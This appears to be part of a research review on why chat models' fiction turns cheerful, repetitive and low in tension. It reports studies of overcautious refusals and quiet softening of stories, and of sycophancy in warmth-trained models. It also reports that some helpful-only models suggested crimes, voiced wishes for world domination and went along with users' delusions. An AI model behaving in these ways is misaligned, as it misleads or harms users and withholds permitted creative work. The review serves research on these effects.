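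### When the plots become repetitive

Stories can also lose variety without losing emotion. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) tested how similar a model's plots are to each other. The researchers gave ten models 44 writing prompts from Reddit and collected human stories that answered the same prompts. Automated judges then read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. The judges used for the main results agreed with human readers a little over 80% of the time.

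If a model tells much the same story each time, the judge will usually match its two attempts with each other. The judge did this in 80% to 90% of comparisons for most models outside the OLMo 7B series, compared with 30.8% for human stories.

Three of the ten models were checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, a smaller model than the one in *Narrative Flattening*. The SFT version was the least repetitive of all ten, at 62.6%. It scored 66.7% when D K and Hatzel used another judge to compare only the OLMo versions and people. In that comparison, the DPO and reinforcement learning versions were more repetitive and closely resembled each other. They left out the base model because it could not write coherent stories, which is another reason for caution about the 32B base model's figures.

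Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the SFT version's self-similarity from 99.2% to 76.9% but had little effect on the later versions. This suggests that the SFT version could still produce other plots when less likely words were sampled more often, whereas after DPO those plots had become too improbable for a higher temperature to make them appear.

The larger OLMo model's writing style follows a similar pattern. When the model continued the same opening five times, its style varied 83% as much after SFT as in the base model, and only 37% as much after DPO. Both results suggest that OLMo's stories became much more alike during DPO. This fits with Hamilton and Mimno, who traced stock story words to OLMo's preference data.

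Repetition and muted emotion are separate problems, since a model could write the same angry story every time. In OLMo, they also seem to have developed at different points in training. On *The New Yorker*, SFT had already removed most of the anger while the model's continuations still varied a good deal.

### Emotions inside Claude

Post-training might have erased a model's grasp of strong emotions or only made the model less likely to express them. Experiments at Anthropic suggest that at least one chat model still has that grasp after post-training.

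In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each of 171 emotions, including desperation, anger and terror. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity on the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is an emotion vector, a pattern of activity associated with that emotion.

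In other texts, the vectors were most active in passages that expressed the matching emotion. When the researchers strengthened a vector while Claude was writing, the text shifted towards that emotion. They also read ten stories for each of 30 emotions and confirmed that the stories expressed the emotion they had asked for. Claude can therefore write an angry or desperate character when told to, at least for a paragraph. If its longer stories lack anger, it's probably not because Claude lacks a concept of anger.

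Claude seems to use the same emotion vectors for itself and for the characters in its stories. These vectors respond to whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. Training that makes the assistant less hostile could therefore weaken hostility in its characters too.

Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude 12 messages from imaginary users, including one whose coworker had taken credit for their work and one with a burglar at the door. The "loving" vector was active just before every reply. That is sensible when answering a frightened person, but the test did not include requests for fiction, so it is unclear whether the vector is also active just before Claude writes a burglar's monologue.

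## The case for harmlessness training as the cause

Yi and colleagues, Ghate and colleagues, and Rettberg and Wigers all suspect that safety or alignment training changes how models write fiction, but none of them tested a model without that training. For harmlessness training to explain positivity bias, three premises have to hold:

1. The data that developers use for harmlessness training penalise dark content in fiction.
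2. The penalty spreads to dark stories that could not hurt anyone.
3. It spreads far enough to brighten stories in which nothing harmful was at issue, such as the one about the estranged sisters.

Someone who gives each of the three premises a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole argument only about 34%. There is also less evidence for the later premises. Developers have published their rules and some of their data, and a few studies bear on whether caution spreads, but almost no research tests whether it reaches ordinary stories.

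### Written rules on dark fiction

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI tells them not to write erotica, extreme gore or depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, except in artistic and other suitable contexts. This rule does not restrict depictions of murder, cruelty or despair. The poisoner's monologue would be acceptable if it contained no usable instructions for poisoning someone, which OpenAI forbids in any context.

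OpenAI's example story under this rule is tamer than the exception seems to require. A user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the approved answer declines to be explicit and offers a non-graphic version. OpenAI may think a request like this, without more context, does not count as artistic. A model that learned from the example would still learn to soften a story, though it would also learn to tell the user it was doing so.

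Writers have less freedom with bigoted characters than with murderous ones. OpenAI's rule allows depictions of hatred from an objective point of view in critical, analytical or educational contexts, but it does not mention art. A novel in which a racist landlord speaks in his own voice could easily fall outside that exception.

OpenAI also gives its instructions different levels of authority. Users and developers cannot override the rule on erotica and gore. The instruction to be creative, which includes not always choosing the safest or most predictable option, is at the lowest level, so even the context of a conversation can override it. If the two conflict, the rule on erotica and gore takes priority.

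In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic relies more on judgement. It acknowledges that valuable fiction can explore sexual abuse, crime or torture from complex perspectives, and asks Claude to weigh that value against the possibility that someone is using a story as a shield. It lists refusing to engage with fiction and moralising when nobody asked as overcautious behaviours. It also lists helping with a "watered-down version of the task without telling the user why", which would include quietly softening a villain.

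Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. If 1,000 people asked for the poisoner's monologue, nearly all would presumably want a monologue, and the rest would learn nothing dangerous from it, so by this test Claude should write the scene.

So neither company's rules call for a general penalty on dark fiction. But training may not produce the behavior the rules describe. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution.

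OpenAI first released the Model Spec in May 2024, almost a year after the version of GPT-4 whose film plots Tian and colleagues studied. A permissive rule from 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI trained a model in 2023.

### Fiction in safety data

Rules affect a model through the examples and scores that developers produce from them. People who want harmful information sometimes present the request as a story, so developers who collect harmful requests will probably collect some that are framed as fiction. If the right answer to these is a refusal or a tame story, the training data could contain many dark premises followed by mild answers.

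What the model learns from these cases depends on the others in the data. Suppose a safety dataset contains 1,000 dark story prompts. 900 of them hide a harmful request and have tame answers, while the other 100 come from people who just want a crime story and have full answers. A model that gives a tame answer whenever the theme is dark will be right 90% of the time. If the developer adds 800 more ordinary crime stories with full answers, the theme no longer predicts which answer is right, and the model has to learn to recognise the hidden request.

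The harmless questions in OLMo's safety data serve a similar purpose, but a model could learn to explain how to kill a computer process without learning to write a convincing murderer in fiction.

Hamilton and Mimno provide a rare count of fiction in a safety dataset. They trained a classifier to find stories in OLMo's post-training data, and it found 101 in the part that came from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. Some of these may not be stories. In a test with equal numbers of fiction and non-fiction passages, about a quarter of those it labelled as fiction were non-fiction, and that share would be higher in a dataset where fiction is rarer.

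The count confirms that safety data can include stories, but Hamilton and Mimno did not report how dark the prompts or how mild the answers were. The first premise is plausible, especially for older models whose developers rewarded flat refusals. To confirm it, someone would have to read the fictional prompts and their answers in several safety datasets.

### Does caution spread to harmless stories?

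Outside fiction, harmlessness training certainly makes models cautious about harmless requests too. Bai and colleagues' early models recommended therapy to users who had only expressed some displeasure, and newer models still refuse many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It would be surprising if fiction were completely unaffected.

The evidence from fiction is more mixed. If the penalty on harmful text spreads to fiction, that would explain why preference optimization weakened OLMo's villains but not its heroes, though safety examples were only about a tenth of the data at that stage. It fits the Moral RolePlay scores less well, since most of the drop occurred among characters who don't set out to hurt people. Refusals were very rare in *StoryScope*, so any spread in those stories must be softening.

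Hamilton and Mimno propose a broader kind of spread. To find out where the 11 stock words in their lighthouse stories came from, they compared the models' stories with published novels and with the fiction in OLMo's post-training data. The figures below are occurrences per million words.

| Word | Published novels | Fiction in OLMo's post-training data | Model stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
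| Elara | 0.0 | 108 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

The models used "Elias" about 900 times as often as novels do and 46 times as often as the post-training fiction does, so they were not simply copying common words. The classifier found 78,958 stories in the post-training data, and only about 3,000 of them (3.8%) contained any of the 11 words.

Much of the other fiction was very different, including fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. Some had crude humour or adult content, which OLMo does not usually write. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment may teach models to prefer the "safest" stories in their data, avoiding adult material and copyrighted characters. They leave this conjecture to future work.

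If they are right, caution affects the story even when the user has asked for nothing in particular. The model would arrive at the lighthouse keeper by avoiding everything risky.

A simpler explanation for the missing fan fiction is that the model learned to write it when asked, and the prompt "Write a story" doesn't ask for it. Three quarters of the post-training stories came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets based on it, and people who got a story about a cartoon character had probably asked for one. Hamilton and Mimno could test this explanation by looking only at stories in the data that answer similarly bare prompts. If most of those feature lighthouses and clockmakers, the model could reproduce them without having a preference for safety.

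A story can also be safe without being happy. A model can avoid copyrighted characters and still write about an original lighthouse keeper who drowns. Hamilton and Mimno note that the stock professions suggest an idyllic, pre-modern world, which fits positivity bias, but they did not measure emotions or endings.

### Where the stock words came from

One result seems to connect the stock words to safety training. Of the sources Hamilton and Mimno list, WildGuardMix has the highest share of stories containing a stock word. The table compares it with three others, and the last column is calculated from the first two.

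| Source | Stories | Share with a stock word | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (safety) | 101 | 22.8% | 23 |
| IF_multi_constraints (instruction following) | 1,650 | 20.4% | 337 |
| UltraFeedback (general preferences) | 341 | 13.8% | 47 |
| WildChat and datasets based on it | 59,276 | 2.6% | 1,541 |

The safety dataset, WildGuardMix, supplied about 23 such stories, less than 1% of the total. The instruction-following dataset supplied almost fifteen times as many at nearly the same rate (20.4%, compared with 22.8% for WildGuardMix). Because the WildGuardMix rate is based on only 101 stories, the true rate for similar material could be from about 16% to 32%, so the difference between the two datasets could easily be due to chance.

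Even the 23 stories may have little to do with safety. OLMo's developers used DeepSeek R1 to write the safety answers in the reasoning round, so a lighthouse in one of those answers could reflect how R1 usually writes. To show that the safety data caused the lighthouses, Hamilton and Mimno would have to remove the safety examples, retrain the model and see whether the lighthouses disappeared.

The stock words also became more common in later stages of the training data, from 3.0% of stories in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in DPO and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. That could help explain why OLMo's plots became so repetitive after DPO. But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answer in each DPO pair. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs would do little to train the model to favour them. Even if the rejected answers mention them less often, the cause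 may still be the difference between the large and small Qwen models that wrote many of the pairs.

Hamilton and Mimno's strongest finding is that a small part of the data can coincide with a very large share of a model's output. This removes one objection to the harmlessness explanation, that safety data make up too little of training to matter. But the finding equally supports instruction-following data as a cause.

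### How small a penalty would be enough

Harmlessness training could make a story about sisters who never make up more positive only if a penalty meant for dangerous content also applied to ordinary sadness. No safety policy discourages such stories, and the penalty on them would presumably be very weak, but preference optimization can amplify weak penalties.

The table uses the formula for the optimum from the first section, with invented penalties. The calculation assumes that the starting model writes the dark version of each story half the time and the two versions score the same apart from the penalty.

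| Dark version | Penalty | Share after training, β = 1 | Share after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poisoning with usable instructions | 2 | 12% | almost 0% |
| A poisoning without instructions | 0.5 | 38% | 0.7% |
| The sisters stay estranged | 0.1 | 48% | 27% |

The penalty on the sisters' story is a twentieth of the penalty on the dangerous one. With β at 0.1, it still reduces the share of stories with the unhappy ending from half to about a quarter, but with β at 1 it makes almost no difference.

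Raters whose preferences matched a penalty of 0.1 would choose the reconciliation 52.5% of the time. A researcher would need roughly 3,000 comparisons of otherwise equal stories to distinguish that reliably from an even split, so someone reading a few hundred safety examples could miss it.

The same arithmetic also weakens the explanation. If the raters who judge helpfulness prefer the unresolved ending by 0.1, their preference cancels the penalty. Like any slight preference, the penalty also has to apply to the same kind of ending on most prompts to have an overall effect.

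Harmlessness training could also make ordinary stories more cheerful without penalising sadness. Anthropic holds what Claude does on its own initiative to a higher standard than what a user has asked for. A murder in a story would be Claude's own choice unless the user had asked for one. A model that applied this standard to fiction would write dark stories on request and mild ones otherwise.

GPT-4 behaved much like this with Oedipus plots, which it rarely wrote unless prompted to. However, OpenAI trained GPT-4, and Anthropic's standard is about avoiding harm and doesn't suggest that a sad ending counts as harm. The similarity shows only that such a rule could produce the pattern.

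Some written instructions could make fiction more positive for reasons unrelated to harm. OpenAI asks its models to be "generally hopeful and positive", without sugar-coating or forced cheer, and its example is a conversation with someone who is struggling to draw faces. If that attitude carries over into stories, the cause is a rule about the assistant's manner, and removing all the safety data would not change that effect.

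### What helpful-only models can tell us

A helpful-only model allows a more direct test. If harmlessness training makes stories brighter, a model without it should write more stories that end badly, even when the prompt does not ask for anything dark.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study from a research fellowship at Anthropic, examined several such models, including helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Qwen models, and new ones that the researchers trained. The researchers did not measure the models' fiction. They had a Qwen model write short stories expressing particular emotions, but used the stories to build emotion detectors, which they applied to answers to ordinary and harmful questions.

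Their sympathy test is the most relevant here. In it, a user describes something painful, such as a bereavement, and then asks about something unrelated. Ordinary chat models almost always expressed sympathy as well as answering the question, while many helpful-only models just answered it. Instructions to be compassionate restored some of the warmth.

The models' emotional tone changed even though the users in this test had not asked for anything harmful. This suggests that harmlessness and warmth are connected in training, perhaps because careful answers to risky requests also tend to be gentle. If so, harmlessness data could make a model's writing warmer even if none of it penalises dark content. But we can't tell from the study whether a model that offers less sympathy to a grieving user would also write a less tender funeral scene.

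The sympathy result also has another possible cause. Helpful-only training can teach a model to do only what the user asks, which would make its answers colder even if harmlessness training had never made them warm.

The models had other problems that would complicate a test with fiction. One of the Qwen models suggested criminal acts to users and sometimes expressed a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests and often expressed regret after complying with others. Most of the models went along with users' delusions. If one of them wrote a bleak story, it might have done so because harmlessness training no longer softened its writing, or because it had become generally hostile. If it wrote a cheerful one, some of its harmlessness training might have survived.

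The researchers also trained some open base models to follow instructions using only harmless maths conversations. Several of these models still often refused harmful requests. They may have learned to refuse from text written by chat models, which is now common on the web, and they could have learned cheerful storytelling the same way. A new model might therefore write cheerful stories without harmlessness training of its own, even if such training caused the habit in older models.

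Published measurements of the endings or tension in helpful-only models' stories are hard to find. Anthropic has trained such models since at least 2022, so it could compare their stories with those of harmlessness-trained models without training anything new. The results would be useful early evidence, but they could not separate the effect of missing harmlessness data from the side effects of making a model helpful-only.

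### The missing experiment

A cleaner experiment would train four copies of the same base model, using helpfulness data only, harmlessness data only, both, or neither.

| | Without harmlessness data | With harmlessness data |
|---|---|---|
| **Without helpfulness data** | Neutral copy | Harmless-only copy |
| **With helpfulness data** | Helpful-only copy | Full copy |

All four copies would need some basic training in following instructions. Maths and coding exercises would work for this because they contain no stories and little advice. Extra exercises could replace any data left out of a copy's training, so that every copy gets the same amount. The base model should date from before text written by chat models became common on the web, or at least rarely refuse requests after the basic training.

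The researchers would also need to remove stories from the helpfulness data, because the raters' taste in stories could otherwise look like an effect of helpfulness. They should run one version of the experiment with stories in the harmlessness data and another without them. If the model's fiction becomes more positive only in the version with stories, the model learned this directly from tame stories. If it becomes more positive in both, caution learned in ordinary conversations has spread to fiction.

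Each copy would write from three kinds of prompt: open ones like the two sisters, dark but harmless ones like the poisoner's monologue, and bleak openings to continue. Readers who did not know which copy had written a story would stop at several points to rate the tension and guess what happens next, then label the ending. The 100-Endings metric could add a second measure of tension if its judge ignored the mood of the predictions.

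The researchers would need about 350 stories from each copy for each kind of prompt to detect a rise in happy endings from 60% to 70%. The open prompts alone would require 1,400 stories, about three times as many as the synopses Tian and colleagues' annotators read. The researchers should also train each copy more than once, because two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

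Suppose that happy endings make up 50% of the neutral copy's stories, 65% of the harmless-only copy's and 60% of the helpful-only copy's. If the two kinds of data work independently, the full copy should reach 75%. If it reaches 90% instead, each kind of data strengthens the other's effect, and there is no simple answer to which one is the cause.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness data brighten stories from all three kinds of prompt | Harmlessness training is a cause of the general bias, at least in this model |
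| Harmlessness data brighten only the stories from dark prompts | Softening is real, but it does not explain cheerful stories from open prompts |
| Only helpfulness data brighten the stories | The harmlessness explanation is wrong for this model |
| Stories brighten only when both kinds of data are present | The cause is the combination, and studying either kind alone would miss it |
| All four copies write equally bright stories, and brighter ones than people do | The bias comes from the base model or the basic training |
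| None of the copies writes brighter stories than people do | The stories removed from the helpfulness data, and the raters' taste in them, become the main suspects |

Tension and endings would need separate tables. Harmlessness data might make endings happier but leave readers just as unsure of the outcome, in which case low tension has some other cause. The data might also teach the model to keep danger brief, which would reduce tension without changing how stories end.

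An experiment that combines all of this is hard to find, but OLMo's developers have trained two copies of an earlier model, one with safety data and one without. If they still have both, they could start by giving each the same few hundred story prompts and asking readers how the stories end.

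## The case for helpfulness training as the cause

Developers reward chat models for clear, complete answers to a huge range of prompts, few of which ask for fiction. Someone who asks how to descale a kettle, for example, wants instructions that cover every step. According to the helpfulness explanation, a model trained this way handles a story like any other request, so it explains what the story means and resolves every question and conflict in the plot.

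This explanation requires only that the standards for a good answer also be applied to stories, not that caution spread from dangerous requests to harmless ones. Some published scoring methods suggest how this could happen. Because no program can check whether a story is good, developers can give an LLM judge a rubric, or list of criteria, and train the model on the judge's scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends rubrics that cover accuracy, coherence, completeness, style and safety. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the judge rates clarity by whether an answer communicates its content "efficiently and unambiguously".

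Both are general methods, but *Writer-R1* (2026) trains models for open-ended writing. It instructs the judge to act as "a rigorous academic reviewer". The method creates a new rubric for each request, so a rubric could still reward ambiguity. *The AI Fiction Paradox* hypothesizes that instruction tuning may reward literal compliance over exploration.

### One prompt and three endings

Suppose the prompt is "Write a short story about a widow who receives a letter addressed to her late husband." A model writes three versions:

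- The widow puts the letter behind the clock, unopened, and lays the table for one.
- The letter comes from a man who once borrowed money from her husband. He repays it, they become friends, and she reflects that kindness outlives the person who showed it.
- The letter comes from a bank. Her husband had secretly mortgaged the house, she loses it, and she reflects that she never knew him.

A judge with a general rubric might score them like this, with invented marks out of five:

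| Criterion | Unopened letter | Repaid loan | Lost house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does what the prompt asked | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Coherent | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Complete | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Clear | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 25 | 25 |

The first version loses marks because it never reveals what the letter says or how the widow feels, though leaving these out may be the best thing about it. Removing the safety row would not change the ranking.

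Suppose the starting model writes the unopened letter 60% of the time and each of the others 20%. If the reward is the total divided by ten, the unopened letter scores 0.5 lower than the others. With β at 0.1, the optimum from the first section cuts the unopened letter to about 1% and raises the other two to about 49.5% each. The model now nearly always closes the plot and states a lesson, even though no safety rule was involved.

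This fits the finding in *StoryScope* that model narrators comment on the theme more often than human ones. It could also explain some of the low tension. Holding back information is a basic technique in fiction, but a model that has learned not to do it in answers may reveal a schemer's secret in her second line. The chat format adds pressure to finish the story, since a model usually has to deliver all of it in one reply, and a story that stops in the middle of things can look like a cut-off answer.

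### How predictable is the next sentence?

If post-training teaches models to leave less unresolved, their sentences should be easier to predict than a human author's, and the gap should be larger for chat models than for base models. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, tested both predictions on 28 open models, counting base and post-trained versions separately.

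Each model read a story from *The New Yorker* or Tell Me a Story up to a certain sentence, then wrote a continuation as long as the author's next sentence. The same model then scored the surprisal of its own continuation and the author's. A word's surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with a probability of 1/20 has a surprisal of 3.0.

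Sui's main measure, pointwise mutual information, captures how closely a continuation follows from the story before it. For each word, it is

log p(word, given the whole story so far) − log p(word, given only the new sentence so far)

Suppose the widow has just lit a fire and the sentence begins "She put the letter in the". Given the whole story so far, the model assigns "fire" a probability of 0.4; given only those six words, it assigns 0.05. The score is log(0.4/0.05), or 2.1. If the author wrote "piano" instead, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the score would be only 0.7, because the earlier story raises the probability of "piano" by a smaller factor.

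The table gives some of the results for *The New Yorker*. The surprisal ratio is the author's surprisal divided by the model's. The context gap is how much more closely the model's continuation followed from the story than the author's did.

| Model | Surprisal ratio, base → chat | Context gap, base → chat |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.20 → 3.30 | 1.81 → 2.20 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2.15 → 2.99 | 1.66 → 1.68 |
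| Qwen3 4B | 2.21 → 3.28 | 1.72 → 1.56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 → 3.90 | 2.06 → 1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 → 2.13 | 2.49 → 2.60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 → 2.07 | 2.03 → 2.03 |

Both gaps were already large in the base models, so post-training cannot be their only cause. Post-training raised the surprisal ratio sharply in most families but not in Llama or Mistral. Those chat models are also trained to help users, so helpfulness training does not necessarily make a model's sentences more predictable. The context gap widened in some families and narrowed in others.

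The surprisal ratio also has a weakness, which Sui investigated. A model is bound to assign low surprisal to its own text. When Llama scored continuations by four other chat models, the ratio dropped to between 1.02 and 1.16. The context gap was more robust, but on *The New Yorker* it still shrank to between a fifth and a third of its earlier size.

This leaves the helpfulness explanation with less support than the headline figures suggest. The measure that grew most in post-training also depended most on models scoring themselves, and Sui did not repeat the independent scoring with base models. Sui defends self-scoring as the cleanest way to see what training did to a model's own probabilities. But if a model's range has narrowed to a few continuations, it will give them high probability even if they would surprise a reader. Some of the growth may therefore reflect the loss of variety that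 D K and Hatzel found in OLMo's plots.

Sui also compared genres, using eight chat models. The context gap was 2.15 for amateur fiction, 1.71 for student essays and 1.73 for news. A model that wrote every genre in the same way could produce this pattern, because human fiction writers have more freedom than reporters to depart from what came before. But the comparison included no base models, so the difference could equally have arisen before post-training.

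A model trained on experts' preferences in creative writing scored less predictable passages slightly higher, with correlations of only about 0.1. Sui acknowledges that word-level measures cannot capture suspense, which depends on when a plot reveals information. For example, a predictable sentence about a widow burning a letter can leave readers wondering for pages what the letter said.

### Emotion lost from harmless text

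Researchers can use summaries to test whether training can remove emotion when harm is not at issue. For example, a request to shorten a stranger's post about a miserable week is harmless.

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarize Reddit posts and news articles that had a clearly positive or negative tone. They compared versions trained only with SFT to versions also trained with RLHF or DPO. They used a classifier to score the sentiment of each summary, then calculated the variance of the scores, which falls as summaries converge on one tone. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

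| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Loss compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 0.210 | – |
| RLHF | 0.05 | 0.184 | 12% |
| RLHF | 0.10 | 0.121 | 42% |
| RLHF | 0.20 | 0.073 | 65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | 20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | 28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | 33% |

The paper's headline figure for RLHF is a loss of 30% to 40%, but its results range much more widely. The RLHF summaries don't seem to have all become equally cheerful, which would also reduce variance. Three annotators who read 50 pairs found them more neutral than the SFT summaries.

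Krasitskii and colleagues mention no harmlessness data in this training. If there was none, preference optimization for good summaries was enough to flatten the emotion.

Their explanation of how it happened is less convincing. They blame the divergence penalty, whose strength is β. But a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to the SFT version, which had the most varied sentiment, so the variance should rise with β. In their results it falls, and they do not explain why. They also attribute about 82% of the suppression of emotional words to the penalty. In their table, however, the positive and negative shares add up to 100% within each part of the objective, so the 82% is the negative share of the penalty's own effect. The reward model's negative share is 58%. Relaxing the penalty on emotional words raised the variance from 0.121 to 0.158, which supports their account, but a result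 so at odds with the theory needs independent replication.

Finished products also flatten emotion. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that summaries from three AI browsers were more neutral than the original for 34.8% of negative articles. The summaries toned down anger in 56.1% of angry articles and added it to only 2.3% of the others. Caution could explain this, since angry news is often about sensitive subjects.

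In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the most common shift in summaries of Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral. It affected 6% to 7% of summaries by Llama and GPT-3.5 and 21% by a small Phi-3 model. Harmlessness training is a poor explanation for this shift because praise for a product is harmless, and a bias towards positive text would not make summaries more neutral. Helpfulness training could explain it, because most people consider a plain summary a good one.

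Krasitskii and colleagues leave open whether their result extends beyond summaries. Stories have a different purpose from summaries, but the result resembles the change in OLMo's fiction, which lost anger without becoming cheerful.

Chat models can add both positive and negative language to writing they revise. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three chat models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The models increased the density of positive words by 37% to 54% and of negative words by 24% to 38%. When the students revised their own essays, both densities changed by less than 5%. One student had concluded that the benefits did not yet outweigh the drawbacks and that perhaps America was not ready. Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku removed the "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce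 the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

That is close to what the helpfulness explanation predicts for stories, but it is a single example that the researchers chose. In another of their experiments, people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and essays by those who relied heavily on a chat model were 69% more likely to take a neutral position. A complete answer to a disputed question may be one that covers both sides. Abdulhai and colleagues did not test base models, so they cannot show which of these habits came from post-training.

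### Warmth and agreement

Some developers also train models to sound warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) examined the side effects in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 1,617 real conversations containing 3,667 exchanges, rewrote each model reply to sound warmer, and fine-tuned five models on the result. The rewriting instructions, quoted in the Indian Express article *‘Warmer’ AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors*, were to add empathy and "validating language" without changing the meaning or facts.

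The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. They were also about 40% more likely to endorse a user's false belief. The study has since appeared in *Nature*. In *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute stresses that models trained to sound cold stayed as accurate as the originals.

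The most useful result for fiction is that Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a developer can make a model warmer without making it more cautious. Many of the helpful-only models in the previous section stopped offering sympathy, which suggested that warmth and harmlessness are connected in training. However, Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether adding harmlessness makes a model warmer.

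A warm model might well give its characters the same reassurance it gives users, so that a father forgives his son where a colder writer would have him hang up the phone. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test fiction, but they could do so by having the warm, original and cold versions of their models write stories from the same prompts. If the warm versions wrote the most reconciliations, that would show that warmth alone can make fiction more positive.

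Agreement with the user is a weaker explanation for positivity bias. A user who asks for the poisoner's monologue wants it to be cruel, so a model trained to go along with users should write it that way. An agreeable model might write a more cheerful story for someone who has just described a bereavement, but agreeableness does not explain why models write upbeat stories when the prompt is only "Write a story", which contains no opinion to agree with.

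### Answers copied from other models

The warmth experiment also shows that a few thousand rewritten replies can change a model's tone. Most of the change came in the first two passes through the data. Developers, including OLMo's, often train on far larger sets of answers from other chat models, so a model could pick up tidy, hopeful storytelling from them regardless of what its own developers' raters prefer.

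Copying could explain why models from rival companies share so many habits, and perhaps why stock words are so common in the stories in OLMo's instruction-following data. Sui suggests that it may also explain why Google's Gemma models had some of the largest surprisal ratios. Google widely uses distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Gemma's base models had ratios of 2.15 to 2.33, similar to those of other families, while its chat models had ratios of 3.29 to 3.90. But OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B also reached about 3.3, and Sui did not test this explanation.

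This explanation can't account for the first model to be copied, which must have learned to write upbeat stories some other way. Copying also makes helpfulness harder to separate from harmlessness. A chat model's answer to a request for a birthday poem reflects all of that model's training, including its safety training, so a developer who uses the poem as a helpfulness example also passes on effects of the safety training. In the four-copy experiment described earlier, people would therefore have to write the helpfulness answers, or the helpful-only copy could learn caution from them.

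### Why complete stories would end happily

The argument from complete answers doesn't fully explain why models write so few sad endings. In the widow's three stories, training nearly eliminated the unopened letter but left the repaid loan and the lost house equally common. A tragedy can be as clear and complete as a comedy, and it can state its lesson just as plainly. If completeness were the whole explanation, models would write tragedies about as often as people do.

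In Tian and colleagues' film synopses, the odds of a gradual rise in fortune rather than a gradual fall were about 33 times as high for GPT-4 as for people. If GPT-4's starting model had matched the human films and training had reached the optimum, the preference needed to produce this difference would depend on β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model. With β at 0.1, the reward model would need to score a rise only 0.35 higher than a fall, and raters with that preference would choose the rise in 59 of 100 comparisons. With β at 1, the gap would have to be 3.5, and raters would choose the rise in 97 of 100. Something must therefore have favoured good fortune over bad, but a slight preference would have been enough if the penalty was weak.

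Helpfulness training could produce this preference on its own, because a good answer usually solves the user's problem. Someone who tells a chat model that her bakery has burned down wants to know how to reopen it. A model that treats a character's trouble the same way will give a fictional baker a neighbour with a spare kitchen. When a problem has no remedy, such as a parent dying, the nearest thing to a solution is acceptance. *StoryScope* found that model stories ended in understanding or acceptance much more often than human ones. The preference could also come from warmth, from harmlessness training, or from raters who enjoy pleasant text.

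Stories about wrongdoers could help to separate these possibilities. If a model solves its main character's problems, the magician would likely keep the painting and the poisoner would likely collect the insurance. If harmlessness training shapes the ending, the magician would likely return the painting and the poisoner would likely confess or go to prison. Researchers could count these outcomes at each of OLMo's checkpoints without training a new model. A rise in punishments would still be ambiguous, because many raters also like to see a murderer caught.

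## The case for rater taste as the cause

A rater who compares two stories may pick the happier one simply because she enjoyed it more, without finding the sadder one harmful or thinking it would disappoint the user. According to this explanation, chat models write upbeat, tidy fiction because many raters made choices like hers and preference optimization amplified their taste. In a similar way, it turned a 62% preference for the sisters' reconciliation into odds of 148 to 1.

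If rater taste is the cause, training on people's choices must be able to make a model's fiction more cheerful, and OpenAI demonstrated in 2019 that it can. Raters must also tend to prefer cheerful stories without being told to, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Training a model to write happy passages

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used people's choices to change the mood of a model's fiction. They first trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, further on a large collection of books. For each short excerpt it was given, the model then generated four continuations of about a sentence each. Paid labellers picked the most "positive and happy" one, considering the moods of the characters and the narrator as well as the events. The researchers then used RLHF to train GPT-2 on these choices.

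Labellers compared new continuations from both models and preferred those from the model trained on 5,000 choices for 88% of 1,024 excerpts. Increasing the number of choices to 20,000 made no clear difference.

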